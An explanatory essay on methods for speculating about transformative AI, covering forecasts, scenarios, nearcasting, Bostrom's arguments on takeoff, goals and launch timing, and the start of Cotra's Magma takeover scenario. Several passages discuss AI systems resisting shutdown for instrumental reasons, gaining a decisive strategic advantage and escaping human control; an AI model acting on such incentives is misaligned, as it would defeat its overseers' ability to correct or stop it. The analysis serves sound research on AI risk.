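# Speculative research on the future of AI: methods for exploring scenarios about transformative AI

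## What speculative research on AI futures is

Speculative research on the future of artificial intelligence is the attempt to work out how AI could change the world before it has done so. Philosophers, forecasters, economists, charitable funders and employees of AI companies produce arguments, stories with dated events, probability estimates, role-play exercises and numerical models. They do this mostly because some decisions about AI have to be made before anyone knows its effects.

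AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess, so governments struggle to decide when to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. It is hard to write one policy that suits all three scenarios.

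Companies and funders have to commit in advance too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set a threshold at the point where its own AI would make two years of progress happen in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Ten years earlier, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, decided to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the background to that decision while insisting that nobody could be confident about when such AI would come.

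History offers less help than one would like. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that human-level general AI has no precedent, which limits what historical analogies can teach. (Their study, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a sign of the times: language models drafted most of the text and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

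### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The central term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky saw that this leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

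- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change Muehlhauser means by "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he attributes this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the original industrial revolution is far larger than those associated with the Black Death and the two world wars.

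Other writers use "transformative" more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found four competing definitions and proposed distinguishing levels of change. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently changed war and diplomacy but little of ordinary economic life. Electricity changed daily life broadly, but on their reading it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation, as farming did, or shift long-run measures of well-being, as the industrial revolution did. An AI as important as electricity would then not count as transformative on Karnofsky's definition.

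Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues use nearly this definition, but they also list others, including AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task and AI that matches the mental versatility of a well-educated adult. A system could meet one definition years before another, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition applies.

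Superintelligence is a higher threshold, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The term became common largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition, as Karnofsky quotes it, compares AI with "humans" rather than "the best humans".

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be the more inclusive term. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might remake the economy and still be unable to do many things an ordinary person can. Conversely, AGI could exist in one company's data centre while the rest of the world carried on much as before. Karnofsky's two definitions differ on this second case, since the short one requires that a transition happen, while the clause about jobs and wages requires only that a system be *able* to do the work.

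### Why the dates come apart

Sarma and colleagues separate three dates. Capability arrives when a system can first do a given task, probably inside the firm that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that capability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, labour markets or national security.

Their example is the electrification of American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. Someone who correctly predicted early on that electricity would transform industry could still have been wrong about the date by decades. Similarly, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

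It is unclear how far the example applies to AI. Software spreads over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. But Inc. Russia reports that the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute, in a letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026, observed that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and that some models may never reach the market. The gap between capability and deployment should be smallest in AI research, because the developer is also the customer, so outsiders would see the consequences of a system before the system itself.

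### One event in four forms

AI systems do not yet do most of the research that produces better AI systems, but this is no longer a far-future prospect. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figure for August 2026, when AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. People take quite different approaches when they write about the possibility of AI doing the remaining 74%.

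A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a way to settle whether it came true. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI, which is more demanding than automating "most" research. Before that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

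Those forecasters disagree about something definite, which is the main strength of this kind of forecast. Deciding who was right would still take some judgement, because the milestone depends on what a company *would* prefer in a choice that no company is likely to face. If the laboratories deliberately slow down, the forecast's condition isn't met, and the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, whether or not its author thinks it the most likely. Written as a scenario, the event might run as follows. In spring, a company's AI agents take over running experiments, and the human researchers read summaries. By August, the agents write code faster than the staff can check it, so the company sets other agents to check it. In October, an error that the checkers missed turns up in the training of the next model, and a minister asks for a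 briefing that nobody at the company can write without the agents' help. In its letter, as Inc. Russia reports it, the AI Security Institute warns of a handover like the one in August. The best-known work of this type, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, also uses dated episodes in the present tense.

A scenario's sequence of events raises questions that a date alone would not, such as who checks the checkers and when the government finds out. But adding detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. It is therefore a mistake to read a scenario as a forecast of its every detail, although authors who attach dates invite comparison with real events. Lifland and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and estimate that the speed-up due to AI is running five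 months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

A forecast can also be used as a scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, how much it would matter, and whether anyone is ready.

A nearcast answers strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. For example, suppose a company has good reason to believe that it could automate most AI research within a year using its existing training methods, and that it can delay for some months before a rival catches up. A nearcast would advise the company on how to use those months. The date hardly matters to this advice, but the advice does depend on the world still looking familiar when the moment comes. Forethought's *The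 first type of transformative AI?* contrasts a path on which AGI arrives while the main institutions are still much as they are now with one on which AI has already greatly sped up the economy and become a far bigger political issue. A nearcast fits the first path much better.

A science-fiction writer could take the same company and give its research system a grudge, a conscience or a secret twin. The story has to hold a reader's interest, but its events don't have to be probable. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless count science fiction as structured speculation and credit it with predictive value for sudden breaks from trend, citing its anticipation of cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy. These successes were picked out afterwards from an enormous literature, without a count of the failed predictions. They show that fiction can widen the range of things people consider,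 but give little reason to trust any particular story.

### What makes the work speculative

Conclusions about transformative AI are speculative in that they rest on argument, analogy, extrapolation and simulation, because nobody can observe the event itself. Researchers argue from the nature of goals to the behaviour of a superintelligence, draw analogies with steam power or electrification, extrapolate curves of test scores, and use role-play to simulate crises that have not occurred.

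In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10%. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at no less than 1%. He had looked at surveys of experts, but most respondents seemed to have answered off the cuff, and he could infer little about what AI would be able to do from trends in computing power. So he relied mainly on long discussions with a few technical advisers, three of them close friends, about recent progress and the remaining obstacles. Most of those conversations were undocumented, which left outsiders almost nothing to check, and he conceded that he could not hope to be highly convincing on the point.

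There is far more to measure now. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers must again take much on trust. These findings also cover only the approach to automated research, and researchers still have to infer whether the acceleration will continue once machines do most of the work. The AI Security Institute's leaders warned the Prime Minister that automation could substantially speed up progress in 2027, but acknowledged in the same letter that they did not know when or by how much. The acceleration could be held back by shortages of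 computing power or fresh training data, or by AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

Whether people reason well under these conditions is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have tested how imagining a scenario affects people's estimates of its likelihood. Researchers have scored old predictions about AI and other technologies against what happened. Forecasting tournaments provide evidence on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Records of tabletop exercises show what participants decided and how their views shifted, and numerical models rest on assumptions that later measurements can contradict. No experiment will settle whether the research is worth the effort, but one can examine the arguments about it premise by premise.

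### Bostrom and Karnofsky

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who also trained in physics, computational neuroscience and logic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024, then founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience.

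Bostrom's new organisation shares its name with the field he pioneered, macrostrategy, which is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. In *Macrostrategy*, a talk at the Bank of England, Bostrom (2016) described the difficulties of trying to maximise the expected long-term value of one's present actions while caring about people in the far future as much as people today. The EA Forum's entry *Macrostrategy* lists existential risk and crucial considerations among the field's conceptual tools. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts. AI is one of several topics in the field, alongside whole brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing.

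Holden Karnofsky came to the subject through philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. In *The "most important century"*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. As a funder, he then had to choose among actions when many that would help if events went one way would do harm if they went another, and he took up nearcasting to help with this problem. He now works at Anthropic, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he helps design the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models. He gives advice about what a leading AI company should do while having a financial interest in two of them, Anthropic and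 OpenAI, through his marriage to Anthropic's president, as he discloses on METR's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

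## Conceptual analysis: Bostrom's method

Bostrom defines his terms, divides the possibilities into a few groups, and looks for claims that hold across many of them. For example, extra computing power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Someone can accept this without knowing who will build the system, when, or how. Bostrom's best-known conclusions about AI likewise include no dates or particular events. The drawback is that data seldom reveal a mistake, so the conclusions depend heavily on his definitions and assumptions.

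### Four kinds of long-run future

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that predictability is a matter of degree. For example, it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. Someone who can rule out even one scenario, or give a good reason for thinking it less likely than another, has made a prediction of sorts. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had argued that societies can prepare for the future without accurate prediction, by keeping their institutions healthy and learning from experience. Bostrom replies that experience is a useful guide only if the past resembles the future in the relevant ways, and that assuming it does is itself a prediction.

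Bostrom's main premise about technology, the "technological completion conjecture", is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, funding decisions would change the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually arrive. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false, since some possible technologies might stay out of reach however long people tried. The conjecture lets researchers replace a question about what people will invent next with one about what the laws of physics permit, which is sometimes easier to answer.

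He sorts humanity's long-run futures into four families:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation falls and recovers over and over again.
- **Plateau:** development levels off, either near today's level or somewhat above it.
- **Posthumanity:** development changes the human condition radically, for instance through an enormous population or extremely long lives.

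Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse and plateau are hard to sustain. An endless cycle needs a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation but never kills everyone. A plateau needs an obstacle that blocks biotechnology, AI and every other route to a posthuman condition, or a decision to give up development everywhere and permanently. Enforcing that decision might take surveillance or mind control so powerful that it would itself transform the human condition.

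The longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay between extinction and posthumanity. Suppose it has a 1% chance of leaving that range in each century. It would then have a 37% chance of still being there after 10,000 years, and a 0.004% chance after 100,000. But if the chance of leaving is 0.001% per century, the chance of still being there after 100,000 years is 99%. Bostrom notes that the argument fails if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough, as it might under a very stable surveillance state.

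The argument therefore gives some reason to think our present condition is temporary, but it doesn't establish how long that condition will last or whether extinction or posthumanity will follow. Bostrom could cite little more than the judgements of a few scholars on the risk of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie estimated a 30% chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought humanity had no better than an even chance of surviving this century. Bostrom warned that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

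### Crucial considerations

Knowing which futures are possible doesn't tell anyone what to do about them. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at a conference on effective altruism, Bostrom (2014) compared the difficulty of deciding what to do with that of finding one's way through a forest. A hiker is working out how much water to pour away to lighten her load when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so it no longer matters how carefully she has been following it.

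Like the loose magnet, a crucial consideration calls for a major change of direction rather than the adjustment an ordinary consideration would require. Bostrom offers a more exact definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on welfare. For them, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, without changing the standard they use to judge value.

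Such considerations often come in series. Bostrom calls a sequence of them that point in opposite directions a "deliberation ladder". One of his examples, partly drawn from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, concerns whether to fund nanotechnology, here meaning the construction of materials and machines at the molecular scale:

1. Fund it, because it could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
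2. Don't fund it, because terrorists or armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
5. Start a huge project immediately, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way. A project that starts early, from a lower base of knowledge, will also take longer, which leaves more time for preparation.
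6. Oppose extra funding, because superintelligence could remove the risk from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so it would be better for superintelligence to come first.
7. Don't oppose it, because a small group can't change national funding much and would alienate the scientists whom it could otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

An eighth step might well reverse the seventh, so someone's advice may depend on where they stopped reasoning. Still, some steps are stronger than others, and one can examine them separately. Steps 3 and 6 both assume that nanotechnology will eventually be developed, as the completion conjecture implies. If the world could permanently refrain from developing it, both steps would be much weaker. Step 5 depends on a claim about how institutions behave, which historians could test against earlier large projects.

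Bostrom suggests several reasons why utilitarians get into this predicament more than people with ordinary aims. One is that billions of people have tried to raise families and have successful careers, and have learned from the results, while nobody has had feedback on an attempt to improve the next billion years.

If more reversals may be coming, Bostrom advises against hasty action, especially if it is irreversible. He recommends more analysis and some inertia. In his view, someone who meets a new argument with radical implications should change their estimates by less than the argument alone seems to warrant, because another argument may soon point the other way. He also recommends giving weight to several moral theories, as if each had delegates in a parliament in proportion to its probability. He advises people who despair of finding a coherent view about the far future to put more weight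 on nearer and more ordinary objectives. He favours making civilisation better at deliberating wisely, though he concedes that a further crucial consideration could count against even this.

Bostrom also looks for "signposts", quantities that people can tell they are affecting and have good reason to want more or less of. "Expected value" is a bad signpost because it is hard to see which actions increase it. His tentative signposts in 2014 included more international cooperation, slower progress in computer hardware, and AI that arrived a little later than it would by default. He also wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it would have time to slow down at the end. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad, and he wondered whether a departmental secretary who set up a useful mailing list for computer scientists might be making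 the world worse by hastening AI. Such reasoning can cast doubt on almost any action, which is a good argument for the inertia he recommends.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies this way of thinking to AI. It covers several paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain as software), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. If one path is blocked, another may still be open, so Bostrom can argue that superintelligence is likely to come eventually without predicting how.

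He then divides takeoffs by speed. A slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book on the forum LessWrong. A government could legislate during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it would have to rely on measures it had already put in place.

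The speed of takeoff also affects whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate the world completely. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before the rival starts. If it lasts 30 years, the two projects' takeoffs will overlap almost entirely, and others will have plenty of time to copy or steal the leader's methods.

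The book also makes two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. So a system might understand human ethics perfectly without having the goal of following it. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more computers, and both would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

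These claims apply to so many designs that little follows from them about any particular one. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are *possible*, not which ones developers are likely to create. A system may also benefit from more resources, but not enough to make fighting people for them worthwhile. Concluding that superintelligence would probably be disastrous requires further premises about how developers will train it, how ambitious its goals will be, and how much power it will have.

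### The growth relation

For the speed of takeoff, Bostrom proposes a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. People supply the effort at first. Eventually the system may supply most of it, a point Bostrom calls the "crossover".

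A simplified case shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that the system does all the work and that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, *I*. Writing *R* for recalcitrance gives

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*

Let *I* = 1 at the start, and let *k* be one year.

If recalcitrance is constant (*R* = *k*), intelligence grows exponentially, as *I* = e^(*t*/*k*), and doubles every 0.69 years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (*R* = *kI*), the greater ability and greater difficulty cancel out. Growth is linear, with *I* = 1 + *t*/*k*, and intelligence reaches 2 after one year. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (*R* = *k*/*I*), the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*. Its solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/*k*), which grows without bound as *t* approaches one year.

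| Recalcitrance | *I* after six months | *I* after one year | Time until *I* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = *kI* | 1.5 | 2 | 99 years |
| *R* = *k* | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.6 years |
| *R* = *k*/*I* | 2 | unbounded | 0.99 years |

All three systems improve themselves, and they start at exactly the same speed. Even after six months, a rough test might not distinguish them. But the time needed for a hundredfold increase ranges from less than a year to about a century, solely because of the assumption about *R*. (Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last row has to fail at some point. It could do so long after the system has left humans behind.)

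Bostrom had made much the same point in words in *The Future of Humanity*. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, because people make the easiest improvements first. An explosion could happen only if intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of each further improvement.

### Diminishing returns

David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for fast growth rests on assumptions with too little support. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In many fields, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. If AI research is similar, *R* will rise as the systems improve. Thorstad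 also considers sustained, accelerating growth an extraordinary claim. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, he thinks people should give it very low credence until its proponents produce correspondingly strong evidence.

One reply, made in *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, is that ideas are getting harder to find but people have also become better at finding them. Economic growth has accelerated over the long run, so this improvement has generally outpaced the increase in difficulty.

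Economists' semi-endogenous growth models make the reply more precise. These models assume strong diminishing returns to research, yet they predict faster-than-exponential growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and its output can pay for more AI workers. The growth relation shows how such reinvestment could offset diminishing returns. Suppose *R* rises in proportion to *I*, as in the linear case, but a better system also earns enough to run more copies of itself, so that optimisation power rises with *I*². The growth rate is then *I*²/*kI*, or *I*/*k*, and growth is exponential again.

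Others dispute what the historical figures mean. The number of researchers has grown 23-fold since 1930, while the economy has grown no faster. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* suggests that ideas may have become harder to find, but that there may also be a problem with how research is done. Drug approvals are also an imperfect measure of how hard ideas are to find, because they depend partly on what regulators demand.

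Thorstad is right that proponents of an intelligence explosion need evidence about growth and can't just point to the feedback loop. But diminishing returns don't by themselves justify very low credence in one, since the effort going into research could rise faster than the difficulty. The economists' models also have a weakness, because their conclusion depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all the relevant work. If progress requires experiments that take months however clever the researcher is, more AI workers will help less than the models imply.

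### Can anyone measure intelligence?

Another objection is that Bostrom never defines intelligence in measurable terms, although his argument relies on its rate of growth. This is a serious problem for the growth relation because, without separate measurements of intelligence and optimisation power, recalcitrance can take whatever value makes the equation hold, so any course of events will fit.

Even the shape of the curve can depend on the scale. If intelligence is measured by the logarithm of *I*, the exponential curve becomes a straight line, although what the machine does is unchanged. Words like "explosion" therefore need a scale that corresponds to something in the world, such as how quickly the system can do a given piece of research. Bostrom's three takeoff speeds are less vulnerable to this objection because he measures them by the calendar time between two levels of ability. This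 requires recognising the levels, but not knowing the ratio between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a more tractable question: if someone invests mental labour in better computers or algorithms, how much additional mental labour do they get back? He calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Others have since built numerical takeoff models to estimate these returns.

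### Systems trained on human text

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* before anyone had built a large language model. He expected low recalcitrance partly because of a "content overhang", meaning that once a system could read well enough, it might rapidly absorb the contents of the world's libraries. Thorstad objects that humanity already has all this knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* thought that the content and hardware overhangs had probably been used up already and that each could happen only once.

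Developers of language models have reversed the order that Bostrom described. They start with the library and use it to teach the system to read and reason, so the benefit of that text has been spread over several generations of models. A sudden leap could still come from another source, such as automated research, but it would be hard to get one from reading the internet again.

The crossover remains a useful concept, and companies now publish figures relevant to it. Anthropic reports that AI does 26% of the company's research with little supervision, which suggests that the company hasn't reached the crossover. The figure is only an indirect measure, because a quarter of the work could account for much more or less than a quarter of the progress.

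The two theses about goals need more care when applied to language models. In the book's examples, a system typically has one definite final goal, such as making paperclips. A language model first learns to predict what people would write, and its developers then train it to behave as they prefer. Nobody writes a final goal into it, and it may not have one. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so this doesn't refute it. But it is misleading to picture developers drawing a goal at random from all possible goals, because a system trained on human text acquires many human concepts, including moral ones. It is still unclear whether such a system will *care* about what those concepts refer to.

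Instrumental convergence applies to a system only to the extent that the system pursues goals. A chatbot that answers one question has little use for survival or money, but an agent with a month-long project has more, since it can't finish if someone shuts it down after a week. The thesis becomes more relevant as companies give their models longer tasks, even though the models came about in a way Bostrom did not foresee.

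### Two recent papers

Bostrom has recently applied the method to more practical questions. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while people and governments around the world buy their shares. Host governments would commit not to nationalise the companies, and the companies would strengthen their internal governance. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the status quo. He says he does not have very high conviction in the model but wants to develop it far enough for people to compare it with alternatives such as a new Manhattan Project.

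Bostrom argues, for instance, that it would share the proceeds more equally than an American state project would. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned AGI in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, and adds that taxes on AGI companies would spread the benefits further.

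The comparison is much less convincing for power than for money. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others, which might go to founders, carry a thousand. If the founders held 1% of all shares, all of the thousand-vote kind, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would control about 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrations and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed. But how equally influence is distributed depends on how lawyers draft the share classes, which the Gini coefficient for stock ownership doesn't measure.

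In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers this analogy to the common comparison with Russian roulette.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people an average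 of only 60 more years, the threshold would be 33%.

Waiting may also make the launch safer, so Bostrom next works out the best delay:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe today, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose *p*₀ is 50%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the optimal choice under the formula is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it removes 50%. As with recalcitrance, the answer depends on an unknown rate of progress.

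Bostrom then adds discounting, risk aversion, quality of life and safety tests. In one version, safety research advances fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can finally examine the real system. This often favours a pause of months or a few years at that stage, and he summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into military programmes, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

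In his 2014 talk, by contrast, Bostrom wanted AI to come a little later than it would by default. The main difference is that the talk was about reducing existential risk, which matters largely because of future generations, while the paper leaves those generations out. He could consistently hold that getting AI sooner is better for people alive today but worse for humanity in the long run.

Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Disturbingly, the simplest model does treat a 90% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 90% of people as equally good, because it counts only the average number of years lived. One can defend the model by saying that the 97% threshold only marks the point where life expectancy stops rising, not a risk that anyone ought to accept, though Bostrom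 headed a table of such thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk".

One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* commented that people would remember the surgery analogy as a case for speed and forget the qualifications. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that complicated ethical questions may require people to study one element at a time. This is reasonable so long as somebody eventually puts the elements together. Bostrom says in his preface to the forum version that he has left the analysis of existential risk for later and might never do it.

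## Nearcasting: Karnofsky's method

Karnofsky, who had grants to make, preferred to pick one possible future and ask what people should do in it, whereas Bostrom looks for conclusions that hold across many. In August 2022 Karnofsky could still name very few actions that would clearly help.

One source of the trouble was a conflict between two "frames", which two of his readers summarise in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*. The competition frame emphasises who develops transformative AI, while the caution frame puts more weight on developers coordinating so that none of them feels forced to rush. Suppose a funder can give a careful AI company enough money to pull ahead of a careless one. The grant looks excellent in the competition frame but bad in the caution frame, because the careless company will probably respond by hurrying. Karnofsky thought people overrated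 the competition frame. But the right balance depends on further questions, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and he found those very hard to answer about an event that might be decades away.

So he asked the same questions about an easier case, in which transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. In one version, it arrives soon and companies build it with roughly their current methods. He took the name "nearcasting" from nowcasting. The news site FiveThirtyEight, for example, used to publish a "Now-Cast" of who would win an election if people voted that day, which is easier to estimate than who will win in November.

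One critic complained that the name gives the method credibility it hasn't earned. People who nowcast elections or the weather have a record of success and soon learn when they are wrong, but nobody can check a nearcast that way. (The critic suggested calling it "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead.) The complaint about the name is fair, but it is less damaging to the method, because a nearcast mostly yields advice of the form "if this happens soon, do that". Such advice can be sound even if the event comes late or never.

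### Why start with the near future?

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. The simplest is that a nearcast gives people a plan to adjust. Once they know what they would do if transformative AI came tomorrow, they can ask how the world will have changed by the time it arrives and which parts of the plan should change.

He also thought that scenarios in which AI arrives early deserve extra attention. They leave the least time to react, and fewer people will have prepared, so each person's preparation matters more. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and an hour of preparation does five times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which favors preparing mainly for early arrival even though it is less likely. But this depends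 on the type of work. A new research institute, for example, might take 15 years to produce results, so founding one would do more good if AI came late.

The third benefit is a weak feedback loop. People who repeat the exercise every few years can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from that. Karnofsky expected to learn more this way than from endlessly refining a plan for a world 30 years off, but he wouldn't call it a good feedback loop. That seems right, because a changed conclusion may reflect only a change in the analyst's opinion.

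His main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the most impressive human knowledge has relied heavily on observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. But he thought the evidence against futurists was weaker than people assume, and that some features of the future are much easier to predict than others. For example, scientists can predict that the world will get warmer over several decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day next month. Similarly, he trusted predictions about what a technology will be able to do, and at what price, more than predictions about which products people will use. On this view, it was riskier to predict the spread of self-driving cars, which also depends on regulators and customers, than to predict that a machine able to do all scientific research would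 have enormous effects.

### Cotra's takeover analysis

Karnofsky borrowed most of his scenario from a colleague, Ajeya Cotra. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) describes an imaginary company called Magma that trains a powerful system called Alex. Magma uses "human feedback on diverse tasks". The company gives a neural network a wide range of difficult tasks, from programming to writing novels, and reinforces whatever scores well with human judges and on other performance measures.

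Cotra makes three assumptions:

- Companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, and don't stop before those systems could defeat humanity.
- The training method keeps working as models grow and tasks get harder, until a system can do frontier research on its own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

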